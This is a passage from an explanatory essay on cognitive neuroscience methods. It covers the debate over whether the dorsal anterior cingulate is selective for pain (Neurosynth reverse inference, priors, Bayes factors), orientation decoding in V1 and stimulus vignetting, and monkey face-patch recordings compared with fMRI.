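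The data are rough. Yarkoni and colleagues (2011) compared the extracted coordinates with a set entered by hand and found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 97%. The software cannot distinguish increases in activity from decreases, and it is right only about 80% of the time about which of two standard atlases a study used. Neurosynth describes the quality of individual entries as "quite low" and relies on their number to average out the errors. It also advises against strong conclusions about fine-grained location, which matters here because the dACC is only about 30 mm long and step 3 spreads every coordinate over a sphere 20 mm wide.

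### The case for pain

In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) objected that the rival theories of the dACC all rested on forward inference. They chose 21 terms connected with pain, executive control, conflict and salience. The forward maps showed at least some dACC activity for every term, which is why so many theories had seemed plausible. On the reverse maps, almost all of that activity disappeared except for "pain", "painful" and "noxious", where it covered most of the region.

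They then took eight evenly spaced points along the midline of the dACC and compared four terms at each.

| Term | Studies using it | Points (of 8) with a significant association | Highest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 410 | 7 | 11.98 (in the dACC) |
| Executive | 531 | 0 | 6.67 (anywhere in the brain) |
| Conflict | 246 | 1 | 5.46 (anywhere in the brain) |
| Salience | 222 | 0 | 6.09 (anywhere in the brain) |

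At all seven points where "pain" was significant, its z-score was significantly higher than those of the other three terms. The evidence tying pain to the dACC was stronger than the evidence tying executive control, conflict or salience to any place in the brain. It was about as strong as the evidence for some textbook cases, such as "visual" in the visual cortex (z = 13.30) and "memory" in the hippocampus (z = 10.41). The analysis used a lenient threshold to give the other terms a better chance of reaching significance. Under Neurosynth's stricter threshold, only "pain" remained significant.

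They also looked beyond the four terms to several hundred psychological terms in the database. "Pain" had the highest z-score at six of the eight points and came second to "clinically" at a seventh. At the eighth, the top term was "chronic pain".

Lieberman and Eisenberger suggested that others had missed the dACC's selectivity for pain because researchers often misplace the region. The forward map for the term "dACC" peaks above it, in the supplementary motor area, and the 2011 paper that introduced Neurosynth had made this mistake when it used the dACC as an example of an unselective region. Yarkoni admitted the error but pointed out that the reverse map for "dACC" falls where it should, so researchers as a group do know where the region is. He also noted that Lieberman and Eisenberger's own influential 2003 study had put the dACC too high. In that study, people who felt socially excluded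 showed activity at a point that Lieberman and Eisenberger took to be part of the brain's pain circuitry, which led them to conclude that social and physical pain share a mechanism. In Neurosynth, the leading terms at that point are about movement, and "pain" is not significant.

Evidence from outside the database supports a role in pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger cite studies of brain damage in people and animals suggesting that the region contributes to the distress of pain but not to the sense of its location or intensity. Mouraux and Iannetti (2018) report in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* that the middle part of the cingulate in monkeys receives about 24% of the projections that carry signals about tissue damage from the spinal cord through the thalamus to the cortex. Yarkoni disputed the word "selective", but he used the cluster of pain activations in the dACC as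 a standard example in his talks.

### Strong evidence of an association of unknown size

Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, objected first to the use of z-scores. A z-score combines the size of an effect with the amount of data, so a large study of a weak drug can produce a higher z-score than a small study of a strong drug. Neurosynth's terms differ greatly in how many studies use them. Suppose a voxel is active in 23% of the studies that use a term and in 5% of the rest. If 410 of 10,903 studies use the term, the z-score is about 15. If only 41 do, the same percentages give a z-score of about 5.

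This objection is correct, but it weakens the four-way comparison less than it weakens the ranking of all terms. More studies use "executive" than "pain", yet "executive" had no significant association at any of the eight points, so a shortage of data can't explain this. Lieberman and Eisenberger also plotted the posterior probabilities, which don't grow with the number of studies in this way, and the pattern looked much the same. "Pain" also ranked first among several hundred terms, but many of those were far rarer, so its 410 studies gave it a real advantage in that ranking.

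When Yarkoni ranked the terms by posterior probability instead, "pain" dropped from first place at most voxels in the dACC. At one voxel, "experiencing" ranked first at 86%, followed by "pain" at 82% and "empathic" at 81%. At another, the top terms were "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned", all at 78 or 79%. Further forward, "happy faces" reached 82%.

Ranking terms by posterior probability also has problems. "Experiencing" is not a theory of what the dACC does, and a rare term can reach a high posterior by chance, which is why Lieberman and Eisenberger had preferred z-scores. Yarkoni agreed that estimates for rare terms are unstable, but said the right response is to withhold judgment until there are more data. That seems fair, though it applies equally to his own list. Neither ranking can identify the best term for the dACC, but the posterior probabilities do show that "pain"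 is not far ahead of the other terms.

### What "selective" has to exclude

Yarkoni also objected that the formal tests compared pain with only three rivals. Other researchers have linked the dACC to fear, to learning what things are worth, and to autonomic control (the regulation of heartbeat and other automatic bodily functions), but Lieberman and Eisenberger tested none of these at the eight points. When Yarkoni compared terms directly, using only studies that mentioned one term and not the other, pain activated the dACC more often than emotion or touch did. It did not differ reliably from salience, fear or autonomic control. Each comparison used only a few hundred studies and could have missed a real difference, but the results don't support the claim that the dACC is selective for pain over any of these last three.

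Even if pain had a clearly stronger association with the dACC than every other term, that would not have shown that the region is selective for pain, because a region can respond more to pain than to fear and still respond strongly to fear. Lieberman and Eisenberger did argue that the other terms had no reliable association with the dACC, but their numbers came from eight single voxels. When Yarkoni looked at the whole region, he found significant reverse associations for several other terms, each in a somewhat different part of it.

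Lieberman and Eisenberger replied on Lieberman's blog, and Yarkoni quotes their reply at length in a second post, *Still not selective*. They distinguished a strong sense of "selective", in which only pain activates the region, from a weak sense, in which pain need only be a more reliable source of activation than "the other terms of interest". They said they had intended the weak sense and would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated" in the title. Yarkoni objected that the weak sense lets authors choose which terms to compare pain with. By leaving out the right terms, someone could use the same database to publish "The dACC is selective for fear", "The dACC is selective for reward" and "The dACC is selective for autonomic control", and all of these papers would be right at once.

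They also explained why they had left out fear and autonomic control. They think of the dACC as an alarm for threats to survival, and pain, fear and a racing heart all belong with such an alarm. Their paper had already proposed something similar, citing activations during hunger, thirst, breathlessness and social rejection as support. This may be a good theory of the dACC, but if it is true, the region is not selective for pain, and a title about pain describes only the best-studied of the states that involve it. Yarkoni is right about this, and it is his most damaging objection because it doesn't depend on any statistical choice.

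Yarkoni proposed a standard between the two. The region should have a robust association with the process and a negligible one with all readily available alternatives, and researchers should make sure that the leading rival theories are well represented. This standard still treats selectivity as a yes-or-no matter. Mouraux and Iannetti suggest treating it as a matter of degree and keeping "specific" for a response that occurs only with pain, which no finite set of experiments can prove. A degree of selectivity has to be measured, and Lieberman and Eisenberger's critics soon reported a figure that seemed to contradict theirs.

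### Why 82% and 12% can both be right

In 2016 ten researchers, including Wager, Atlas, Yarkoni and Poldrack, published a letter titled *Pain in the ACC?*. They picked one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain. The database contained 647 studies with an activation within 8 mm of that point. Wager and members of his laboratory read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and sorted them by topic. Only 12% were about pain, while half were about cognition and 20% about social or emotional processes. A researcher who inferred pain from activity there would usually be wrong.

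Lieberman and colleagues (2016) replied in *Pain and the dACC* that such a count favours whatever topics researchers study most. They argued for comparing the share of each topic's studies that report activation in the region (the hit rate), and for giving every topic the same "fair" prior.

The two sides were answering different questions, and a hypothetical database shows how both figures can come from the same brain region. Of its 10,000 studies, 4% are about pain. A point in the dACC is active in 23% of the pain studies and 5% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of 4.6. It is therefore active in 92 of the 400 pain studies and 480 of the 9,600 others, so pain studies account for 16% of the 572 activations. If the database instead had 5,000 pain studies and 5,000 others, with the same activation rates, the point would be active in 1,150 pain studies and 250 others, and pain studies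 would account for 82% of the activations.

The assumed 4% is close to the actual rate. "Pain" appears in 410 of the 10,903 studies, or 3.8%, and using that as the prior would make the answer 15%. The next table applies the same Bayes factor of 4.6 to a wider range of priors.

| Probability of pain before the scan | Probability after activation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
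| 0.9 | 0.98 |

Lieberman and Eisenberger had warned that a posterior of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance that an activation came from a pain study, because Neurosynth used a prior of 0.5. They reasonably treated the figure as a kind of effect size. But they also wrote that pain "can be reliably inferred" from dACC activity, which is a claim about the probability of pain and so needs a realistic prior. When Yarkoni set the prior to the term's actual frequency in the database, the posterior for "pain" reached a brain-wide maximum of about 20% in the posterior insula and was no higher than 10% in most of the dACC.

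The actual frequencies can also mislead. "Motor" appears in about 18% of studies. If dACC activity provided no evidence about movement, the posterior for "motor" would still be 18%, higher than the 16% for pain. Yarkoni found that "motor" ranks above "pain" throughout the dACC on this measure, and it is the better guess for the topic of a randomly chosen study. But the ranking depends much more on what researchers study than on what the dACC does. Yarkoni had chosen the uniform prior for the website for this reason, and he thinks neither prior accurately reflects how often people are in pain.

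The 12% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Half of the studies near the point were about cognition, but if half of all fMRI studies are about cognition, the activation is no evidence of cognition. The letter doesn't give each topic's share of the whole database. For pain, the 3.8% can serve as an estimate of that share, although it comes from counting a word rather than reading abstracts. A rise from 3.8% to 12% implies a Bayes factor of about 3.5, and a posterior of 0.78 under the uniform prior. The critics' count therefore agrees fairly well with the numbers they used it to dispute.

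Lieberman and Eisenberger called one spot in the dACC selective for pain. If 12% of the 647 studies with an activation within 8 mm of that spot were about pain, that would be about 78 studies, or roughly 19% of the 410 that use the word "pain". About 5% of the other studies in the database have an activation that close. On these figures, four out of five pain studies report nothing within 8 mm of the spot, though many may report something elsewhere in the dACC.

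A Bayes factor between 3.5 and 4.6 is moderate evidence, stronger than the 2.3 that Poldrack found for language in Broca's area. Activity in the dACC should therefore raise our confidence that a study involves pain. But the evidence falls well short of making the dACC an indicator of pain unless there was already good reason to expect pain, in which case the scan adds little.

### Words, expectations and strong stimuli

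The hit rates themselves may be wrong, whichever prior we choose. Yarkoni pointed out that Neurosynth's terms are words that authors use, not mental states. A paper on grief may use "pain" as often as a paper on burns, or the word may appear in a discussion of someone else's theory of the dACC. According to Neurosynth, its maps for broad topics such as language, working memory and emotion come reasonably close to those from careful hand coding. Yarkoni accepts words as stand-ins for processes when the claim is loose, but thinks they can't support a claim that a region is "selective".

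Researchers' expectations also influence which coordinates they report in their tables. If pain researchers expect to see the dACC, they are more likely to look there and report what they find, which raises the hit rate for pain but not for other topics. Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledged this bias. Yarkoni thought people overstate it, and according to Neurosynth, it affects individual studies and hand-made meta-analyses just as much. That defends Neurosynth against those alternatives but doesn't make its hit rates more accurate.

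Yarkoni was more worried about the strength of the stimuli. Researchers can easily cause real pain in a scanner with a hot plate or an electrode on the skin. Experiments on emotion usually show people pictures, and few volunteers feel disgust or fear nearly as strongly as they would in life. Suppose the dACC responded to pain and fear in the same way. If a small study detected the response to strong pain 60% of the time and the response to mild fear 20% of the time, the database would show a ratio of 3 in favour of pain. That ratio would come entirely from the difference in stimulus strength, and more studies of the same kind wouldn't change it.

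There is some sign of this in the data. When Yarkoni compared pain with almost any other term, large parts of the brain were more active for pain and very few were less active, and it is unlikely that most of the brain is selective for pain. But the strength of the effects can't explain everything. Lieberman and Eisenberger pointed out that "executive", "motor" and "visual" all have strong reverse associations in other regions, so the tasks behind these terms had effects strong enough to detect in at least some of the brain.

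A database doesn't measure how strong each experience was, so researchers need experiments that match it. Mouraux and Iannetti argue that researchers should compare pain with sensations that are equally unpleasant, attention-grabbing and relevant to what a person should do next. Their example of an unpleasant, salient sensation without pain is the sound of fingernails on a blackboard. When experimenters matched touches and sounds to painful heat for salience, fMRI and electrical recordings from the scalp showed very similar responses, including in the cingulate. People born unable to feel pain also showed a similar response. Mouraux and Iannetti conclude that most of the activity these methods detect is not selective for pain, though they don't rule out that some brain activity is.

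This is hard to reconcile with the Neurosynth result, in which "salience" had no significant association at any of the eight points. The discrepancy may arise because, as Wager and colleagues note, "salience" has several meanings in the literature, and a study can use a loud, startling noise without calling it salient. Here the controlled experiments deserve more weight than the word counts, because the experimenters knew at least roughly what their subjects were feeling.

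### Later comparisons of pain, control and emotion

Grouping words that tend to occur together can reduce the dependence on single words. De la Vega, Chang and colleagues did this with 9,721 Neurosynth studies in *Large-Scale Meta-Analysis of Human Medial Frontal Cortex Reveals Tripartite Functional Organization* (2016). An algorithm sorted the words in the abstracts into 60 topics, and they kept 35 psychological ones. "Memory" could then count towards a working-memory topic or an episodic-memory topic, depending on the words around it. They divided the inner surface of the frontal lobes into zones by grouping points that tend to be active along with the same other parts of the brain. They then trained a classifier to predict from a study's topics whether the study reported activation in each zone.

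The middle zone, which includes the dACC, was preferentially associated with cognitive control, pain and negative emotion. For each topic, the team reported the log of the ratio of how likely the topic was in studies that activated the zone to how likely it was in studies that didn't, so the result did not depend on the choice of prior. Yarkoni and Wager were on the team, but the method treated all 35 topics alike, so no one could leave out a topic that competed with pain. The result still doesn't quite test Lieberman and Eisenberger's claim, because the zone is larger than the dACC, and Poldrack's analysis of cubes around Broca's area showed that selectivity drops as the region grows. A small area selective for pain could lie inside a zone with many functions. When the team divided the zones into nine smaller regions, they found differences between neighbours, but every region still had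 several associations.

Kragel and colleagues (2018) made a more direct comparison in *Generalizable representations of pain, cognitive control, and negative emotion in medial frontal cortex*, using brain images rather than words or published coordinates. The images came from 270 people in 18 studies, six each on pain, cognitive control and negative emotion, and each domain included several kinds of task. Using equal numbers of studies amounts to giving the three domains equal priors. They then looked for patterns across voxels that different kinds of pain share with each other but not with control or emotion, and did the same for the other two domains.

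They found such patterns for all three. The pattern for pain was in the anterior midcingulate, another name for much of what Lieberman and Eisenberger call the dACC. The pattern for cognitive control was in nearby parts of the dorsal midcingulate, and the pattern for negative emotion was further forward and lower, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These results are more favorable to Lieberman and Eisenberger than the 2016 letter was. They suggest that the region carries information about pain that can't be reduced to a general process such as conflict detection, and that this holds for more than one way of causing pain. The patterns for pain and cognitive control are also so close together that blurring coordinates over 20 mm would easily merge them.

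This finding does not establish the title's claim, however. A pattern that distinguishes pain from two other domains may not distinguish it from itch, hunger or a sudden loud noise. The finding also concerns what information the region carries, whereas Lieberman and Eisenberger's concerned when it is active. Wager and colleagues had already cited single-cell recordings in which only a small minority of dACC neurons respond to pain, while others respond to attention, reward or movement. The region has something like 550 million neurons, enough for a pain population and several others, so there is no reason to expect one label to describe them all.

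### The databases in 2025 and 2026

Neurosynth later renamed its "forward inference" and "reverse inference" maps "uniformity test" and "association test" maps. According to Neurosynth, the old labels were a mistake because they refer to probabilities calculated with Bayes' theorem, whereas the maps show z-scores. The website also dropped a tool for custom analyses, partly because users were reading too much into the results. Researchers still look up what brain maps mean. *Neurofunctional Correlates of Emotional Dysregulation*, a meta-analysis from April 2026, used Neurosynth's terms to help interpret its maps of over- and underactive regions.

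Later tools handle language better. Searching by exact words finds few studies when the description is detailed. Of about 14,000 articles, only 29 contain all five words in "read pseudo-words vs. consonant strings". NeuroQuery, which Dockès, Poldrack and colleagues released in 2020, takes a whole passage of text and predicts where a study matching it would report activations. In *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping*, it predicted the coordinates in unseen articles better than Neurosynth did, though Neurosynth was not designed for this. Text2Brain, from 2022, does something similar with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Both tools predict a brain map from a description, which is forward inference, so even a better prediction of where pain studies report activity does not show what else activates the same place.

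*Neurosynth Compose* (Kent, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Neurosynth's successor, a web platform with 37,648 studies and about 1.3 million coordinates extracted in advance by software. Users choose the studies that fit their question, correct errors and separate the coordinates by contrast, so that those for "painful versus non-painful heat" are kept apart from the others in the same article. The original Neurosynth pooled all the coordinates from a paper, and could not distinguish physical from emotional pain if both papers used the word "pain". Users can then test their selection against a larger set of studies, with a version of the old reverse inference map. Kent and colleagues were also testing large language models that extract methods, participants and results from an article's text, with researchers checking the output.

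These changes solve much of the wording problem. A person or language model reading the methods section can determine that the subjects held a hot plate, whatever words the abstract uses, and can record a decrease in activity as a decrease. With proper labels for whole topics, Wager's hand count could also cover all 647 studies and, more importantly, the thousands that did not activate the dACC, which would supply the missing base rates.

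The other biases come from the literature and remain in any database built on it. If authors leave an unexpected activation out of their tables, it can't be recovered from the article. If nearly all experiments on fear induce only mild fear, the hit rate will be too low even if every study is labeled correctly. Kent and colleagues plan to add full statistical maps from studies that share them. These would help with selective reporting, because a map contains every voxel and not just the peaks that an author chose to list. They would not correct for the mildness of the fear experiments or for the share of studies about pain, which reflects what researchers decided to study.

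## Line orientation and face identity: what voxels can and cannot resolve

A full statistical map keeps every voxel of a study, but it can't separate neurons that the scanner measured together. Researchers have argued about whether pattern decoding can separate them, mostly in studies of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to process input from the eyes. Most neurons in V1 respond best to lines of one orientation, such as vertical. Neurons that respond best to the same orientation sit together in columns that run through the depth of the cortex, and in people the full set of orientations repeats about every 2 mm. A voxel 3 mm wide therefore contains columns for every orientation and should respond about equally to each orientation.

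In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong nevertheless decoded the orientation of striped patterns called gratings from voxels of about that size. They and others suggested that decoding picks up small irregularities in the columns. Roth, Heeger and Merriam write in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (2018) that this idea inspired a large literature that used decoding to look for similar small biases throughout the brain. The idea implies that a classifier can detect populations of neurons much smaller than a voxel. If it is wrong, many of those studies need another explanation for their success.

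### Uneven mixtures

The columns inside a voxel are unlikely to balance exactly, because they vary in size and shape and the edges of the voxel cut through them at arbitrary places. One voxel may contain slightly more tissue that responds most strongly to vertical lines, and its neighbour slightly more that responds most strongly to horizontal ones.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every neuron in a voxel prefers either vertical or horizontal lines. A voxel with only vertical-preferring neurons would give a signal of 10 for a vertical grating and 2 for a horizontal one, and a voxel with only horizontal-preferring neurons would do the reverse. A mixed voxel would give the average of the two, weighted by the proportion of each type of neuron.

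| Share of neurons preferring vertical | Signal for vertical | Signal for horizontal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 52% | 6.16 | 5.84 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In principle, a classifier can identify orientation from voxels that each have only a tiny imbalance, if it combines enough of them. Suppose that noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each measurement. With a single 52% voxel, the best possible classifier would name the right orientation 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 100 such voxels, some responding slightly more to vertical and others to horizontal, a classifier that had learned which were which would be right about 95% of the time if the errors were independent.

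But the classifier would do equally well if the imbalances came from something other than columns, as long as they stayed the same across scans.

### A map across the visual field

Neighbouring points in V1 respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so the area contains a distorted map of what a person sees. In 2011, Jeremy Freeman and colleagues argued that orientation preference follows this map. If a person looks at the centre of a clock face, voxels that respond to the region around 12 or 6 o'clock prefer vertical lines, those for 3 or 9 o'clock prefer horizontal ones, and those in between prefer lines that slant towards the centre. Researchers call this a radial bias. It varies over centimetres of cortex, so a classifier could use it to decode orientation without any information about individual columns.

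The group later tested this by moving the scanner's slices by half a voxel, which was 1 mm, or half the distance over which the columns repeat. Accuracy did not change measurably. Roth and colleagues argue that the shift should have eliminated any decoding based on columns. That is too strong, because each shifted voxel still covers half the tissue it covered before, and irregular columns would preserve some of its bias toward particular orientations. But accuracy should at least have dropped if decoding depended mainly on the columns.

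### The edge of the window

The coarse map might not reflect neurons' preferences at all. Experimenters usually show gratings through a window, often a ring around the point the subject is looking at. In 2014, Thomas Carlson proposed that the edge of this window creates the radial bias.

Cutting off a grating adds components to the image near the cut. These mainly have other stripe widths where the stripes run parallel to the edge, and other orientations where the stripes meet it at right angles. Suppose a voxel pools neurons of every preferred orientation, all of which respond best to the same stripe width. These neurons respond little to the new widths, but some of them respond well to any new orientation. The voxel therefore responds more when the stripes meet the edge at right angles, even though it has no preferred orientation. At a circular edge, those stripes point towards the centre,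 so the voxel shows a radial bias.

Roth and colleagues call this effect vignetting. They built a computer model of V1 with filters for different orientations and stripe widths. At each location, they summed the outputs of all the orientation filters, which should have removed any orientation preference. When they gave the model the gratings from the 2011 study, it still showed a radial bias.

They then showed the gratings through two windows that should have opposite effects, a set of concentric rings and a set of wedges pointing at the centre. The edges of the rings and wedges run at right angles to each other, so the model predicted that each voxel's preferred orientation would turn by 90 degrees when the window changed. A neuron's true preference does not depend on the window, so if decoding relied on columns, a classifier trained on gratings seen through rings should also work on gratings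 seen through wedges.

Thirteen people viewed gratings that stepped through 16 orientations, one every 1.5 seconds, while a demanding task at the centre of the screen kept their attention off the stripes. Decoding worked well when the training and test scans used the same window, but accuracy fell below chance when they used different windows. If the two windows had produced unrelated patterns, accuracy would have been at chance, or 1 in 16, so the lower score means that the classifier was making consistent errors. Its answers were off by 90 degrees, since shifting the labels for one window by that amount raised accuracy almost to the level within a single window.

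The remaining gap was small (p = 0.046). The team thinks it may have arisen because the two windows shared an inner and an outer border, which would keep some voxels from changing their preference. The team does not rule out a weak signal from the columns, which would have the same effect. The model also predicted single voxels poorly, with correlations of only 0.26 and 0.20 between predicted and measured preferences. The team attributes this to several sources of measurement noise, which is plausible, but other influences could also contribute. The change of sign across windows is much harder to dismiss, and it shows that the window was the main source of information in this experiment.

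Voxel size provided another test. Smaller voxels mix fewer columns, so a signal from columns should get stronger as voxels shrink, but an effect of the window should not, because neighbouring neurons respond to the same part of the window. Five of the subjects were scanned with voxels of about 2 mm, and the others with voxels of 1.2 or 0.9 mm in a more powerful scanner. The results were the same, with no sign of a signal from columns even at 0.9 mm, which is less than half the distance at which the columns repeat.

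Softening the edges of the window, which several groups had tried, does not solve the problem. Any change in contrast produces the effect, and a gradual change spreads it over more of the image. Smooth-edged windows affected the scans about as much as sharp-edged ones.

### Voxels that break the pattern

Arjen Alink and colleagues argued for a finer signal. In 2013 they reported that decoding does not require a map that extends across V1. In 2017 they reported that a considerable number of voxels reliably preferred lines pointing towards the centre and others reliably preferred lines at right angles to those, with opposite preferences found close together. A single radial map cannot produce this mixture.

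Roth and colleagues reply that Alink's 2017 experiment used a window with both circular edges and edges pointing towards the centre, so vignetting should have produced both preferences. This fits their theory, but they predicted the effect of Alink's gratings and did not reanalyse the scans. Vignetting alone can give two voxels opposite preferences if they respond to different edges of the window, but not if they respond to the same spot in the visual field. Alink's results therefore rule out the simplest version of the coarse map, though they don't establish that the scans picked up columns.

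Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, later used photographs instead of gratings and found a coarse orientation map that the window can't explain. They used scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions, and fitted two models to every voxel. The simpler model accounted for the part of the image the voxel responded to and the stripe widths present there, but weighted all orientations equally, so it could capture vignetting but no true orientation preference. The fuller model could weight each orientation separately.

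On average, both models explained about 3% of the variation in new data, and the simpler one did slightly better in the typical voxel. The fuller model had 57 parameters and the simpler one had 8, so the fuller model partly fitted the noise in noisy voxels, but it predicted new responses better than the simpler one in voxels with clear signals. The preferred orientations in these clearer voxels changed smoothly across the visual field in a roughly radial pattern. The team then removed everything the simpler model could explain and fitted the fuller model to what was left, and the map hardly changed. When they fitted the fuller model to the simpler model's own predictions, they got a random map, so the procedure does not create radial maps by itself.

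Freeman's group was therefore partly right in 2011. V1 does have a coarse orientation map of its own, although the windows in earlier experiments exaggerated or hid it. The map's smoothness also counts against the uneven-mixture theory, since random samples of columns should give neighbouring voxels unrelated preferences. The 2022 article says the result settles the debate. It does so for the main source of orientation signals at the scans' voxel size of 1.8 mm, but a scattered signal too weak to disturb a smooth map could still exist.

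### Which decoding results survive

Kamitani and Tong also found that when people attended to one of two overlapping orientations, a classifier could tell which one from activity in V1. The stimulus was the same in both cases, so any change in the pattern, coarse or fine, shows that attention affected V1. As Roth and colleagues point out, this conclusion does not depend on columns. In a 2005 study, John-Dylan Haynes and Geraint Rees decoded the orientation of gratings that their subjects could not consciously see, and their conclusion does not depend on columns either.

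Claims about what individual neurons prefer are less secure. A later study decoded orientation from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eyes to V1, and reported this as evidence that the nucleus itself is tuned to orientation. The gratings appeared in a ring-shaped window, so neurons with no orientation preference could have produced the same result.

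### Faces in the monkey brain

Decoding can also fail when the neurons do carry the information. To find such a case, researchers need to know what the neurons are doing, which usually means recording from electrodes in a monkey's brain. Macaques have six small regions in each temporal lobe, called face patches, that respond more to faces than to other things. The patches lie in similar places in different animals, so researchers can find them with fMRI and use the scans to guide the electrodes.

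Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, compared recordings from single neurons with fMRI scans for the same faces. They tried to decode the viewpoint of a face, such as frontal or left profile, and the person's identity. They could decode both from the neurons, but only viewpoint from the scans. According to Neuroskeptic's *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the monkeys saw five men from five angles each. The team recorded neurons in four monkeys and scanned five, but only one animal was in both groups.

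Dubois's doctoral thesis (2013), *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, describes an earlier version of the experiment in more detail. It used 20 photographs, showing four men from five viewpoints each. The neurons came from three monkeys and the scans from two others. Dubois analyzed 68 neurons in the middle patches, 105 in an anterior patch called AL and 159 in a patch further forward called AM, all recorded while the monkey saw every photograph at least three times. He trained the classifier on two responses to each photograph and tested it on the third. With the 159 neurons in AM, it identified the men almost perfectly, whichever way they were facing.

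The scans used voxels 1 mm on a side, small by the standards of human studies. An iron-based contrast agent injected into the blood roughly tripled the signal relative to the noise. Each photograph stayed on the screen for 24 seconds at a time, moving slightly, and the monkeys earned juice by keeping their eyes on it. Over ten runs, each photograph appeared about five times.

The scans carried clear information about viewpoint. The classifier did better than chance in the middle patches, AL, and AM of both monkeys, and most of its mistakes matched those it made with neurons. Neurons in AL respond similarly to left and right profiles, so a classifier often confuses the two, and it did so with the AL scans as well. In that patch, the error patterns from the scans and the neurons had a correlation of about 0.78 in each monkey.

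Dubois could not decode the men's identities from the scans. In AM, decoding was no better than chance in either monkey, although decoding from the neurons there was almost perfect. Dubois tried larger and smaller patches and several ways of choosing voxels, but none worked. In one monkey, the classifier recognized one of the men well from the middle patches and AL, but his photographs were noticeably brighter than the others.

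A second analysis supported the same conclusion. Dubois measured how different the responses to each pair of photographs were, once with neurons and once with voxels, and found that the two sets of differences partly agreed. Scrambling the identity labels in one set hardly reduced the agreement, but scrambling the viewpoint labels eliminated it, so the agreement came almost entirely from viewpoint.

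### Why identity disappeared

A shortage of data can't explain the difference. Both tests used the same scans, and identity had slightly more data, with about 25 blocks for each man and about 20 for each viewpoint.

Dubois considered two other explanations. The first was noise, since scans are often worse towards the front of the temporal lobe. But the signal in one monkey's AM was about as clear as in the other's middle patches and AL, where viewpoint decoding worked. The second was that too few neurons respond to any one person to affect blood flow. Responses did become more selective towards the front of the brain, but neurons in AL were slightly more selective for viewpoint than for identity.

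The neurons were, however, arranged differently in the two areas. In AL, neurons within 1 mm of each other tended to prefer the same viewpoint, but there was no sign that they preferred the same people. In AM, neighbours had somewhat similar preferences for both, though the similarity was much weaker than for viewpoint in AL.

To estimate how much this matters, suppose one of the imaginary voxels from earlier contains 40,000 neurons, each equally likely to prefer face A or face B. If the neurons' preferences are independent, the share that prefers A will typically be within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%. If the neurons instead come in clusters of 400 that share a preference, the voxel contains only 100 independent clusters, and the share will typically differ from 50% by about 5 points.

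| Arrangement of the neurons | Typical lean of a voxel | Accuracy with 100 voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of 400 | 5 points | almost 100% |
| The orientation example above | 2 points | 95% |
| No clusters | 0.25 points | 58% |

With no clusters, the classifier would need about 6,400 voxels to reach 95%. In the thesis, AM had 95 voxels in one monkey and 116 in the other, counting both hemispheres. The real responses were more complicated, but the calculation shows why 159 neurons recorded separately by electrodes can be enough when millions of neurons averaged into voxels are not. Each voxel averages its neurons' preferences before the data can be analyzed for a pattern.

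Clustering is the best explanation Dubois considered, and AL is the strongest evidence for it because the two kinds of information came from the same patch and the same scans. The main weakness is that most of the neurons came from other animals. Dubois partly addressed this by analysing 28 AM neurons from one of the monkeys he had scanned. These neurons also carried information about both viewpoint and identity, although accuracy for identity was much lower, as expected with so few neurons.

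The experiment also doesn't rule out detecting identity with fMRI. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports using activity in a face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus to tell which of two famous people a volunteer was looking at. The two results are compatible. Neurons in the human region may have more orderly preferences than those in the macaque patches, or the celebrities may have differed in ways other than identity, as the man in the brighter photographs did. Distinguishing between these explanations would require recordings from human neurons.

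### When neurons and scans point to different things

Dubois turned to the monkey data after several disappointing results in people. Earlier recordings in epilepsy patients had found neurons, nicknamed Jennifer Aniston neurons, that respond to one familiar person whether the patient sees a photograph or reads the name. Dubois scanned volunteers shown Brad Pitt, Matt Damon and Tom Cruise, and found no significant sign of such responses, even in the regions where neurons had responded this way in the patients.

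In another experiment, fMRI did not reliably detect the preference that electrodes had recorded, but it did show a strong response to something else. Electrodes in patients had shown that neurons in the right amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, respond more strongly to animals than to people or landmarks. Dubois scanned two groups of volunteers, 13 with 3 mm voxels and 14 with 2 mm voxels. With one set of pictures, a small cluster in the right amygdala responded more to animals in the first group, but in the second group it appeared only with a more lenient threshold. With the pictures from the electrode study, it did not appear in either group. Faces activated the amygdala on both sides in both groups, although the neurons had not responded especially strongly to them.

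Averaging may explain why the response to animals was so faint, but it can't explain the strong response to faces. Dubois suggested that the scans reflected signals arriving at the amygdala more than the firing of its neurons. But the slow voltages recorded by the same electrodes, which should reflect arriving signals, did not favour faces either. The electrodes sampled a few neurons in patients with epilepsy, while the scans covered the whole amygdala in healthy volunteers, so the results may differ because the tissue or the people did.

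### fMRI adaptation

Before decoding became popular, researchers tried to detect mixed populations of neurons with fMRI adaptation, a method that relies on many neurons responding less when a stimulus is repeated.

Suppose half the neurons in a voxel prefer face A and half prefer face B, with the same signals as before: 10 for the preferred face and 2 for the other. Either face gives an average signal of 6, so decoding cannot distinguish them. Now suppose repeated exposure to face A makes the neurons that prefer it respond half as strongly to everything. Face A then gives a signal of 3.5 (the average of 5 and 2), but face B gives 5.5 (the average of 1 and 10). The stronger signal when B appears shows that the voxel contains neurons that can tell the faces apart. Unlike decoding, adaptation works even if the two populations are equal in number and thoroughly mixed.

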